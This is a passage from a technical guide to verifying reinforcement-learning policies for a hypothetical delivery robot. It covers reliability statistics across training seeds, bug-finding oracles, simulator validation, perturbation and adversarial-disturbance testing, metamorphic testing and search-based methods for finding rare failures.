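The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it ignores the worst and best quarters of the results. The risk measures use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score that a fraction α of results do not exceed. With α = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of results.

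Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of two million steps for each algorithm on each task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. Comparing only medians would not have shown this difference. After training, both ranked relatively low for reliability, so a team that chose its algorithm by median performance could end up with a policy whose results vary more from trial to trial.

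Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies them to test how the choice of reward function affects training reliability. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for public policy decisions in simulated populations, calculates dispersion at the beginning, middle and end of training. Its algorithms that account for uncertainty had more dispersed rewards than the plain versions, so a method meant to handle uncertainty can still train less steadily. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, ranks algorithms by task-specific measures with and without the reliability measures, and the same algorithm came first in both rankings.

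Safety engineers need to adapt the measures in two ways. Chan and colleagues apply them to rewards, where low values are bad, but the dangerous tail is the upper one for timesteps in unsafe zones. They also use the measures to rank algorithms, but the most reliable of five algorithms may still be unacceptable, so an assurance case needs a fixed limit, such as "no more than one training run in 20 fails SR1".

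### Ten seeds, two failures

Suppose the vehicle's developers train it with ten seeds, run the internal tests on every policy, and get success rates of 8%, 12%, 72%, 74%, 75%, 76%, 77%, 78%, 79% and 81%. SR1 requires 60%.

| Summary of the ten runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 63.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 43% to 83% |
| Median | 75.5% |
| Interquartile range | about 5 percentage points |
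| Interquartile mean | 75.4% |
| CVaR (worst 20% of runs) | 10% |
| Runs that fail SR1 | 2 of 10 |

The mean passes, although no run scored near it and two failed badly. The median and interquartile range look even better. Only the last two rows show the failures plainly, and the simple count requires no statistical analysis.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms by their interquartile mean, which drops the bottom and top quarters of the results and averages the rest. With ten runs, it drops two at each end and gives the next run at each end half weight, so it leaves out both failed vehicles. Patterson and colleagues report that its designers intended it mainly for collections of tasks, where a few trivially easy or nearly impossible games would distort an ordinary mean. On a single safety-related task, it leaves out the failed runs that engineers need to see.

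Agarwal and colleagues report the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval. A computer draws ten results at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. In the example, about a third of the draws contain three or more failed runs, so the interval is wide, from roughly 43% to 78%. Reporting it would at least show the developers that something was wrong.

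This method works less well for one vehicle than for a benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues tested it by training algorithms 100 times or more on the 26 Atari games and drawing small samples from the results. They resampled within each game separately, which is called stratified bootstrapping. Ten runs per game gave good intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. But ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores, whereas the developers have only ten. Agarwal and colleagues warn that bootstrapping is less useful for a single task with few runs, because it assumes that the sample resembles the full range of possible results.

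Ten seeds can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a common algorithm, on a simple navigation task where about 5% of runs performed very badly. About 60% of the time, a set of ten runs included none of these, which made average performance look better and more consistent than it was. They found that about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation in this case. That is optimistic for a safety claim, because with a 5% failure rate, 20 runs would still include no failures more than a third of the time. A team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

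Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting a tolerance interval, a range that contains a chosen share of all possible runs with a chosen confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it does not shrink to zero width as the number of runs grows. If a team assumes nothing about the distribution of results, it needs at least 46 runs for the range from worst to best to contain 90% of all possible runs with 95% confidence.

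Developers have no good reason to exclude the two failures as outliers until they can explain them. Patterson and colleagues compare this with animal experiments, where researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that impair performance on particular tasks. In other experiments by Patterson and colleagues, the agents in a few DQN runs learned to jump off a cliff immediately every time, which could not be dismissed as a measurement error.

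The training settings also need testing. The vehicle's developers could raise and lower the learning rate, the network size and the amount of exploration by 20%, one at a time, with ten seeds for each change. These 60 extra runs would show whether success depends on one narrow combination. If the best value lies at the edge of the range tested, Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range. After choosing the settings, the developers should train again with new seeds, because the chosen combination may have performed best partly by luck.

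### If only one policy is deployed

A manufacturer could object that the failed policies never leave the laboratory, since the vehicle carries one frozen policy and the verifiers test it directly. The manufacturer is right about the present danger from this vehicle. Two failed runs out of ten do not make a well-tested policy any worse, and a policy that fails verification is unacceptable even if all ten runs went well.

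The other seeds matter once the team has to retrain. If two runs in ten fail and the team retrains four times a year, the chance of at least one failed run that year is 59%. Internal tests would catch a vehicle that reaches its goal only 8% of the time, so failures like that waste mainly time and money. The dangerous runs pass ordinary tests but fail in rare situations, and a team that has trained only one policy cannot know whether its method produces them.

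Training with other seeds also helps to show how lucky the chosen policy was. The delivery vehicle passed its internal test of SR1 with 60.2%. If nine other seeds had scored around 50%, developers should suspect that a favourable set of trials contributed to this result, especially if they had picked the best of the ten. If the other nine had scored around 75%, the developers would have chosen an unusually weak policy.

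Reusing a lucky seed does not guarantee another successful training run. The *GzDRL* runs with a shared seed produced identical policies, but Agarwal and colleagues note that some graphics processors and software libraries introduce randomness that a seed does not control. Even exact repetition would only reproduce the old policy under the old conditions. A new range sensor changes the observations from the first timestep, so the same seed leads to a different training run.

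### A slow learner or a faulty program?

When a training run fails, the algorithm may need more experience, or its code may contain a mistake. Mistakes in RL code often produce no error message. The doctoral thesis *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, 2026) lists several such bugs from a popular RL library. One reverses a sign in the part of PPO that encourages exploration, and the program still runs but learns less well.

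Doubling the training budget can help identify a slow learner, which should keep improving. But a faulty program may also improve a little, and a sound one may be stuck on a hard task. A more informative test would be to give the program an artificial task whose solution the tester already knows.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, automated this idea. Their test oracle labels a whole training program as buggy or sound, in these steps:

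1. It picks a few reference states at random and assigns each a random "correct" action. Together these form an intended policy.
2. It writes a reward function that pays the program for following the intended policy. Fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, gives partial credit. Each step scores the similarity of the state to the nearest reference state, multiplied by the similarity of the action to the intended one.
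3. It trains the program for hundreds of rounds and averages the score in each round.
4. It fits a straight line through the averages. A falling line counts against the program, and so does a lasting collapse after the score has settled.
5. It repeats this with ten intended policies and reports a bug if fewer than 70% of them show healthy learning.

An agent that learns slowly should still pass, because the line only has to rise, even slightly. The researchers tested the oracle on 56 buggy program-and-task combinations and five correct ones. They compared it with a panel of five people who watched animations of the behaviour before and after training and studied the reward curves. The oracle found 19 of the 56 bugs, and the panel found 31. The panel raised one false alarm and the oracle raised none, but with only five correct cases, an oracle with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about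 a one-in-three chance of raising none.

In his later thesis, Zhang describes a version without the check for collapses and with a threshold of 60%. Both changes make the oracle slower to report a bug, and it found only 13 of 56 bugs. He concludes that it is not significantly better than human judgement. A likely reason for the misses is that many bugs slow learning without stopping it, and the oracle allows slow learning. Even on the easier of the two tasks, testing with the oracle takes 600,000 steps, more than twice the vehicle's largest possible training budget.

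Zhang's other oracle, which he and his colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, draws on Lyapunov stability theory. In control engineering, a system is stable if an energy-like quantity keeps falling as the system moves, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The oracle builds a reward function around such a quantity and checks whether the program learns to reduce it. Zhang conjectures that correct RL software will learn to do this and faulty software will not.

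In the stronger of the two settings he highlights, the Lyapunov oracle beat human judges by 53.6% on accuracy, 50% on precision and 18.4% on the share of bugs found. The underlying rates can be calculated from these relative gains and his other figures. Half of the programs contained bugs. The judges found about 68% of the bugs but also wrongly flagged about 68% of the bug-free programs, so their accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The oracle found about 80% of the bugs and wrongly flagged about 27% of the bug-free programs, for an accuracy of 77%.

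That is good enough to show a team where to look, but not to establish whether a program is faulty. If only one program in ten were faulty, about three quarters of the oracle's alarms would be false. A team could run the oracle whenever it changes its training software, before training with dozens of seeds, and have a programmer inspect the code after an alarm. A pass doesn't rule out a bug, since the oracle misses about one in five.

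### Is the simulator good enough to learn in?

All these repeated runs are affordable only in simulation, so the evidence is no better than the simulator. For a physical vehicle, the team could compare simulation and reality at several levels:

- **Motion:** Drive the real vehicle with a recorded series of wheel speeds, replay the same series in the simulator, and compare the paths.
- **Sensors:** Park the vehicle at measured distances from the goal, the obstacle and the zones, and compare the readings, including their delays.
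- **Events:** Touch the obstacle at low speed from several angles and check that the simulator registers a collision each time.
- **Whole missions:** Run the same frozen policy in both places and compare success, collisions and time in unsafe zones.

The mission tests measure the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues define, but for each requirement separately rather than for the return. The team should set aside some real recordings while it adjusts the simulator. Otherwise it may fit the simulator to particular drives without learning anything about other drives.

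How much simulator error is acceptable depends on how close the result is to the required threshold. In general verification, the vehicle's collision rate was 5.4% against a limit of 10%, so it would still pass if the simulator underestimated collisions by two percentage points. Its success rate was 60.8% against a minimum of 60%, so it would fail if the simulator overestimated success by one point.

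After training, the team should repeat the motion and event tests along the paths the policy tends to take. The policy may have learned to exploit simulator errors that validation before training missed, such as an undetected collision at the obstacle's edge.

### What better sample efficiency would change

Researchers have tried to reduce the need for simulation by designing algorithms that learn from less experience. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game, while the older standard benchmark allows 200 million frames. 100,000 steps would take under five hours at the speed of the physical Breakout rig that Zhou and colleagues built, so a team could train ten seeds on real equipment in about two days.

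But published gains are a poor basis for such a plan. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined algorithms on six simulated control tasks with budgets of 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Once they accounted for uncertainty, most of the algorithms did not consistently outrank those they had reportedly improved on. A team that adopts an algorithm for its efficiency should measure how much experience the algorithm needs on the team's own task, over many seeds.

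Faster learning can also make coverage worse. If a dangerous layout appears once in 200 random episodes, the vehicle's 500 episodes will include two or three examples. An algorithm that reaches the same average success after 100 episodes would have a 61% chance of never encountering the layout. The shorter training plan would have to include such layouts deliberately.

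## How do you test a trained policy under changed conditions?

The delivery vehicle's verification trials changed only the starting positions. To test for policy brittleness, verifiers also have to change the sensors, wheels and floor. A perturbation plan lists these changes, called perturbations, with their sizes and the results the policy must still achieve.

### From the operating domain to a perturbation plan

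Verifiers can start with the description of the operating domain, because most lines in it contain an assumption that could be slightly wrong. For example, "dry indoor floors" doesn't specify how slippery a polished floor is.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing RL algorithms under changed conditions, sorts changes by where they enter the cycle of observation and action: observations, actions, dynamics (how the world responds to an action), rewards and costs, timing, and the scene or task itself. A frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, so verifiers can leave out changes to rewards, but they should add changes to the starting state and to the behaviour of other agents. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, includes one in which a second robot arm gets in the way of the first.

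The plan below is one possible plan for the delivery vehicle. I invented the numbers for a vehicle that the developers have retrained with some variation in energy, sensors, wheels, timing and floor.

| What varies | Inside the training range | At its edge | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: energy | 240 units | 225 units | 200 units |
| Observations: noise in obstacle readings (standard deviation) | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm, 8 cm |
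| Actions: right wheel's speed as a share of the command | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Timing: delay before the wheels respond | 1 timestep | 2 timesteps | 3 timesteps |
| Dynamics: floor grip compared with normal | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Layout: number of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other agents | none | none | a second vehicle crosses the route |

The limits of the operating domain may differ from those of the training range. If the sensors can be off by 6 cm in normal service, the vehicle must meet its requirements at 6 cm even though its training stopped at 4 cm. The requirements no longer apply at 8 cm, but a test there shows how much margin the vehicle has. Chen and colleagues organized their tests of a walking humanoid robot similarly. Some of its policies had trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and the tests went up to 80 milliseconds. Of the 31 test conditions, two were undisturbed,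 six were inside the training range, eighteen were on its boundary and five were beyond it.

Testers should base the ranges on measurements of real equipment where possible. For a two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues took the delay from hardware logs (83 milliseconds) and made it the second of four test levels, so the tests covered conditions both milder and harsher than those on the real robot.

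The test plan has to state how often a perturbation's value changes as well as its size, because a sensor with 4 cm of noise redrawn at every timestep has a different fault from one that always reads 4 cm too long. The perturbation's timing within the episode can matter just as much. Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021), in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, trained a policy to bring a simulated high-speed aircraft down from 30 km to 3 km in an emergency. Moderate pushes during the first 20 seconds had no effect, but the policy could not recover from a push between 25 and 30 seconds.

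Finally, a perturbation should not change the task. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, distorts the policy's observations of the hands and keys but never the fingering it has to follow. If a test also changed the target, a failure would be hard to interpret.

### Running the tests

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the pass limits. For the vehicle, these are SR1 to SR3, and the plan must state whether they apply to every condition in the operating domain or only to an average.
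2. Run the undisturbed policy on, say, 1,000 random layouts to get a baseline, and save the layouts. If every later condition uses the same ones, an easier set of layouts can't explain a difference in results.
3. Change one factor at a time, through all its levels.
4. Change several factors together.
5. Plot each safety measure against the size of the change, with the pass limit as a horizontal line. This is a degradation curve.

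Verifiers who set the limits after seeing the curves will be tempted to put them just below the results.

The fourth step needs to limit the number of conditions tested, since seven factors with four levels each have 16,384 combinations. For factors that vary continuously, such as grip or noise, testers often choose the conditions with a Latin hypercube. To choose 50 conditions, they divide each factor's range into 50 slices and use every slice of every factor exactly once, in random combinations. The 50 conditions then cover each factor's range evenly, which 50 purely random draws might not.

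When each factor has only a few settings, testers can use a covering array, a list of test conditions in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs at least once. Four factors with three settings each have 81 combinations, but a covering array can include every pair in nine conditions. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

Raz and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to choose starting conditions for the aircraft outside those used in training. All descents succeeded only when the starting altitude varied by no more than 5%. When they also added random errors of up to 4 degrees to the aircraft's commanded angle, they found a failure after 1,000 trials. A shorter test could have missed it, and finding such rare failures efficiently takes a deliberate search.

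### Sensor noise and a second obstacle

Suppose the retrained delivery vehicle has to work in a warehouse where staff sometimes leave a second obstacle on the floor. The team first has to return to Stage 1, because the original operating domain has only one obstacle and SR3 limits collisions with "the obstacle". The policy needs no new inputs, because a second obstacle only makes more of the sixteen obstacle sensors detect something nearby.

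The verifiers test five levels of noise with one and two obstacles, running 1,000 trials per condition. The results below are invented. Figures in bold fall outside their limits, which apply up to 6 cm of noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | One obstacle: reached goal | One obstacle: collided | Two obstacles: reached goal | Two obstacles: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 4% | 74% | 6% |
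| 2 cm | 78% | 4% | 73% | 7% |
| 4 cm (edge of training range) | 76% | 5% | 69% | 9% |
| 6 cm (edge of operating domain) | 72% | 6% | **58%** | **15%** |
| 8 cm (outside operating domain) | 61% | 12% | 41% | 27% |

The policy passes when either factor is changed alone. Noise of 6 cm adds two percentage points to the collision rate, and so does the second obstacle. With both, the vehicle collides on 15% of missions, rather than the 8% expected if the effects added up. One possible explanation is that the vehicle can swerve too late or too widely and still avoid a single obstacle, but not when it is between two.

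Averaged over the four noise levels in the operating domain, the vehicle with two obstacles reaches the goal on 68.5% of missions and collides on 9.25%. These averages meet both limits, so they would hide this failure. The verifiers therefore had to decide beforehand that the limits apply to each condition separately.

On the curve for one obstacle, collisions hardly increase until 6 cm and then double by 8 cm, so the vehicle is safe only while its sensors stay within specification. The assurance case would need evidence that someone cleans and checks them. For SR2, the curve should show the share of missions with more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.

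### Random noise, the worst case and new situations

The noise in this example is a random disturbance drawn from a distribution, and its effects partly cancel out. A worst-case disturbance is the most harmful one within a fixed bound. If δₜ,ᵢ is the error added to sensor i's reading at timestep t, the tester looks for the values that minimise the expected return, subject to |δₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every t and i.

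A safety tester would instead maximise the probability of a collision. The third kind of change is a new situation, such as the second obstacle, where the readings may be accurate but show something absent from training.

A policy that copes well with random noise can still cope badly with the worst case. Suppose that the vehicle's steering responds equally strongly to all 48 sensors, and that an error of ε in one sensor changes the steering by one unit. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 4 units. If every error has size ε and pushes the steering in the same harmful direction, the effect is 48 units, twelve times that standard deviation, which random trials would almost never produce.

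Gu and colleagues compared random false readings with ones chosen by a language model on a simulated four-legged robot. They gave the language model the task, the robot's current state and its reward. The disturbances it chose, limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, reduced performance more than random ones from the same range.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing RL policies, used the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation. For each input, it calculates whether an increase or a decrease would do more to turn the policy away from its preferred action, then shifts the input by the full ε in that direction. On Mountain Car, the attack mostly succeeded at the start and while the car was building up momentum. A method like this finds a bad disturbance but not necessarily the worst one, so a policy that survives it may still fail under another disturbance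 within the same bound.

A policy that withstands worst-case disturbances can still do poorly when conditions change in other ways. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a learning method on simulated robots. The trained policies held up at every level of a disturbance designed to lower their estimated future reward. But when the robots' body shapes changed, performance fell by 42.1% even at the mildest of three levels of change.

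How much a worst-case failure matters depends on the requirement. SR3 limits the probability of a collision, and the errors caused by dust on the sensors aren't selected to be as harmful as possible. A worst-case failure alone therefore doesn't show that the vehicle violates SR3. It matters much more if somebody could tamper with the sensors.

### How small errors grow over an episode

An RL component makes many decisions in a row, so a low error rate per decision can still produce a high failure rate per mission. If one decision in a thousand led to an unrecoverable mistake, a mission of 250 timesteps would fail 22% of the time.

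An error at one timestep can also affect later ones. A slightly wrong reading moves the vehicle slightly off course, so its next observation comes from a place it would not otherwise have visited. If training rarely included that place, the next decision is likely to be worse. However, the vehicle senses the goal again at every timestep, so it may steer back on course.

Whether the policy can recover depends partly on the type of error. If the noise is independent at each timestep and has a standard deviation of 4 cm, its average over 25 timesteps has a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, while a constant error of 4 cm stays at 4 cm. In the published verification trials, the closest starts were 0.2 metres from the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues count anything under 0.1 metres as a collision. A constant error of 4 cm would take up 40% of the 10 cm margin between those distances.

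Delays can be even harder to recover from. Chen and colleagues delayed the actions of a simulated hopping robot by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), and its policies lost about two-thirds of their score. They explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, whereas another machine might only move more slowly. Verifiers who checked single decisions would miss this, because an action may be right for the moment the policy observed but wrong by the time the motors carry it out.

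### What controlled experiments have found

Researchers first measured this kind of failure systematically with new layouts rather than faulty sensors. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, with four seeds, then tested them on unseen levels. The difference between training and test scores is the generalisation gap. Agents trained on few levels memorised them in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

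Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The number of training levels a policy needs depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds. The delivery vehicle trained on at most 500 layouts, and results from these games can't show whether that was enough. Its developers could find out by running the finished policy on the training layouts and comparing the result with the 60.2% it achieved on new ones. A small gap would not prove that the policy works well. In some of the Procgen games, the gap was small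 only because agents played badly on both training and new levels.

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, with the same rules and controls. Later benchmarks change those conditions too. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially if the policy had been trained without noise.

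In the largest comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed to be robust, under 220 perturbations, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations but only 5.1 under the strongest. Algorithms did not reliably do best under the type of change they were designed to withstand. Combined changes lowered scores more than any single change and left even the strongest algorithms below half their normal score. A team therefore can't cite its use of a "robust" algorithm as evidence that its own policy is robust.

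A good score under changed conditions is weak evidence of safety. When Chen and colleagues tested two policies for opening a drawer with a robot arm under such conditions, each succeeded about 99.6% of the time, but one kept the arm within its limit for joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Recent work on robots that follow written instructions shows similar drops, though these systems usually learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. *RoboPRO* (2026) describes policies that are close to perfect in standard tests but deteriorate sharply after modest changes in camera position, lighting or wording. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares seven systems that succeed on 79% to 97% of undisturbed tasks but only 40% to 63% of perturbed ones. The ranking also changes, with one system falling from 95% to 49.67% and another from 94% to 58.33%. These averages depend on which perturbations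 the benchmark includes, so they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in service.

These tests show which changes deserve attention. Delayed actions reduced the systems in *LIBERO-MOR* to about 48% of their normal success rate on average, and an extra distracting object reduced them to 78%. The visible size of a change does not reliably predict how much it hurts performance. On the two-armed robot of Chen and colleagues, blurring the camera image altered it by 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the image seven times as much but barely affected performance.

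### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so it works even when testers have no oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), as with an RL component's individual decisions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. A tester who doesn't know the sum of a and b can still check that the program returns the same result for b and a. The review also describes testing driving systems on the same road scene in different weather, where inconsistent behaviour suggests a fault.

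Gross and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

A tester can use a rule that if a program's inputs x and y are related in one way, its outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related in another. For an RL policy, the input can be a whole starting situation and the output the resulting episode. The tester runs the policy from one situation, changes the situation in a way that has a predictable effect, runs the policy again and checks whether the two episodes satisfy the rule.

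If a policy solves a hard situation, it should also solve an easier one. Gross and colleagues applied this rule to Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. They started the policy in various positions, then repeated the runs with the pole closer to upright. In over 100 cases, the policy balanced the more tilted pole but dropped the straighter one. Ordinary testing might have missed these failures because the first run of each pair succeeded.

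Testers could take a mission that the delivery vehicle completed, remove the obstacle, and check that the vehicle still succeeds. They could also mirror the whole layout and check that the vehicle still reaches the goal without a collision. It does not have to take the mirrored route, because a vehicle that always passes obstacles on the right could still be safe. If chance affects the outcome, testers have to compare success rates over many runs.

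Some relations can't reveal anything about the policy. One example is the relation that a vehicle that reaches its goal with 200 units of energy should also reach it with 250. Energy is not among the policy's 48 inputs, so the vehicle would drive exactly the same way and arrive again. Gross and colleagues warn that many relations are ineffective because they test trivial properties. They also stress that satisfying the relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a vehicle that crashes in both the original and the mirrored layout satisfies the mirror rule.

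### If developers train on the perturbations

Like the trials near the obstacle, a perturbation test no longer exposes the policy to unfamiliar conditions once developers train for it. They can add sensor noise and slippery floors to the simulator, a method called domain randomisation, until the policy passes. One could reasonably object that the test is then worthless.

If the operating domain includes noisy sensors, the vehicle should train with them, and the assurance case needs evidence that it can handle the noise. Training with disturbances can even improve performance, as Gu and colleagues found for one safety-focused algorithm. But good results under the disturbances used in training can't support a claim about changes nobody anticipated.

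Holding back some values doesn't solve this problem, because a policy that trained with 2 and 4 cm of noise will probably manage 3 cm. Verifiers therefore need to hold back whole types of perturbation, such as delays or a second obstacle. Robustness sometimes carries over from one type to another. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, an algorithm that trained with varied physics also coped best with delayed actions. Because robustness doesn't always carry over, verifiers can use a held-back type to test whether it does for a given policy.

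If delays are a known hazard, keeping them out of training makes the test cleaner but the vehicle less safe. Verifiers could instead hold back types of change from just outside the operating domain, or test with a known hazard once and then give it to the developers for the next round of training. Even if the vehicle copes with two or three held-back types, verifiers can't estimate the probability that it will cope with the next unexpected one, because they can't draw a random sample from everything that might go wrong.

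## How do you find the rare failures of a policy that usually succeeds?

Random trials find failures easily when a policy fails often. The delivery vehicle failed about 40% of its missions, so its developers had plenty of failures to study. Suppose they retrain it until it collides on only one mission in 1,000. A verification run of 500 random trials would then have about a 61% chance of containing no collision, and the verifiers would need 1,000 trials on average to see the first one.

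Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how many random tests it took to find a first failure in four agents that each failed fewer than 0.3% of 100,000 random tests. The average was 492 tests in Cart Pole and 2,177 in Mountain Car. These simple simulations take seconds, but at 30 seconds per run, 2,177 tests would take 18 hours. Search-based testing aims to find failures sooner by choosing trials in which the policy is more likely to fail.

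### The search loop

The tester first describes a scenario as a list of numbers. For the delivery vehicle, 23 numbers would do: its starting position and heading, and the positions of the goal, the obstacle and the eight unsafe zones. The tester also needs a score for how near a run came to failure, because a plain pass gives no hint about what to try next. For collisions, this could be the shortest distance between vehicle and obstacle during the mission. The loop then runs as follows:

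1. Create a set of starting scenarios, at random or from missions that failed during training.
2. Run the policy in each scenario and score the result.
3. Pick the scenarios with the worst scores. Change some of their numbers slightly, or combine the numbers of two scenarios.
4. Discard any new scenario that breaks the rules of the task.
5. Run and score the rest, and save every scenario in which the policy violates a safety requirement.
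6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

If the vehicle passes the obstacle at 30 cm, the search might move the goal slightly further behind the obstacle and reduce the gap to 18 cm. Turning the vehicle's starting direction away from the goal might then bring it within 10 cm, which counts as a collision. Hill climbing adjusts one scenario at a time in this way and can get stuck when no small change makes the score worse. A genetic algorithm works on a population of scenarios and combines pairs of them, so it is less likely to get stuck.

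Step 4 keeps the search from producing failures that no policy could avoid. In a parking task, for example, failing to park because another car is in the target space would not reveal a flaw in the policy. Lin and colleagues trained separate agents to confirm that the failed scenarios in three of their four tasks could be solved.

A search has to score episodes by the requirement it is testing. A search for near misses with the obstacle may never find a mission with 40 timesteps in unsafe zones, so SR2 needs its own search. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, searched for episodes in which a team of agents shares its rewards unevenly. They scored episodes by a fairness index instead of the team's return, and on average found over three times as many unfair episodes as the strongest of four other methods with the same budget.

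### Four ways to guide a search

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced STARLA, a genetic search over whole episodes instead of starting conditions. It cuts two recorded episodes at points where the policy judges the situations to be similar, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It also alters single states and lets the policy continue from there. Three scores guide the search:

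- **Return:** the search prefers episodes with low reward.
- **Predicted failure:** a model trained on earlier episodes estimates the probability that an episode contains a failure.
- **Uncertainty:** the search prefers episodes in which the policy's preferred action was only slightly more probable than the next best, because a small change could tip the decision.

The prediction works only if the model gets a simplified description of each episode. The Cart Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states, which Zolfagharian and colleagues grouped by how much future reward the policy expected from each action. The model classified 63% of episodes correctly with about 195,000 groups and 97% with about 1,000. Much coarser groups lost useful information and made the predictions worse.

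In Cart Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failing episodes with a budget of 5,441, while random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, STARLA found 466 with a budget of 2,948, while random testing found 390. These comparisons don't count the random episodes that start STARLA's search as part of its budget. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's advantage fell to 25% in Cart Pole and 11% in Mountain Car.

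The policies also failed in about 33% and 13% of episodes under random testing, so STARLA's lead is weak evidence of how well it would work on policies that rarely fail. The policy may also act differently from the recording during a replay of STARLA's joined episodes. When it does, Zolfagharian and colleagues show it the recorded state instead of the actual one. They defend this by arguing that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are imperfect. Some of the failures may still depend on this substitution, so a safety team should check whether they also occur without it.

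Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, reduced the number of simulator runs needed to find failures. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on the policy's training log, which records the scenario of each episode and whether the policy failed. The network predicts the probability of failure in a new scenario. It is a surrogate model, a substitute for the simulator that takes less compute. INDAGO uses these predictions to search for likely failures and runs only the most promising scenarios in the simulator.

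INDAGO relies on the assumption that situations where a half-trained policy failed remain difficult for the finished one. Biagiola and Tonella discard the earliest failures, which are of little use because an untrained policy fails almost everywhere. In some versions of the search, INDAGO also calculates which number in the scenario most influences the prediction and changes that number.

Biagiola and Tonella tested INDAGO on policies that park a car, make a humanoid robot walk and drive a car on a track. Each policy had trained until it succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes. They used each search method to choose 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. INDAGO found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generates many random scenarios and runs the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

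INDAGO did this with a poor predictor. On the parking task, only 24% of the failures it predicted were real, and it identified only 17% of the real ones. A search can still work despite such errors if the predictions guide it in roughly the right direction, because the simulator checks the final result.

Chance affects the outcome on the humanoid and driving tasks, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each of those scenarios ten times and counted a scenario as a failure if the policy failed in more than five runs. That rule is too lenient for the delivery vehicle. A layout in which the vehicle collides in four runs out of ten would not count as a failure, even though SR3 allows collisions on only 10% of missions overall.

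The vehicle's developers would also need a longer and more detailed training log. INDAGO learned from about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes per task, but the vehicle trained for only 500, and its training plan doesn't include recording the layouts.

Fuzzing is an older technique that tests a program on large numbers of altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapts it to policies. It keeps a pool of scenarios and uses reward to decide which to alter next. It also estimates how unfamiliar the states in each episode are and favours scenarios that lead to unfamiliar ones. It has no surrogate, so it runs every candidate in the simulator.

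Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search itself as an RL problem, in which a second learner chooses the disturbances at each timestep, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state of the simulation, the learner looks for the sequence that maximises

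Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

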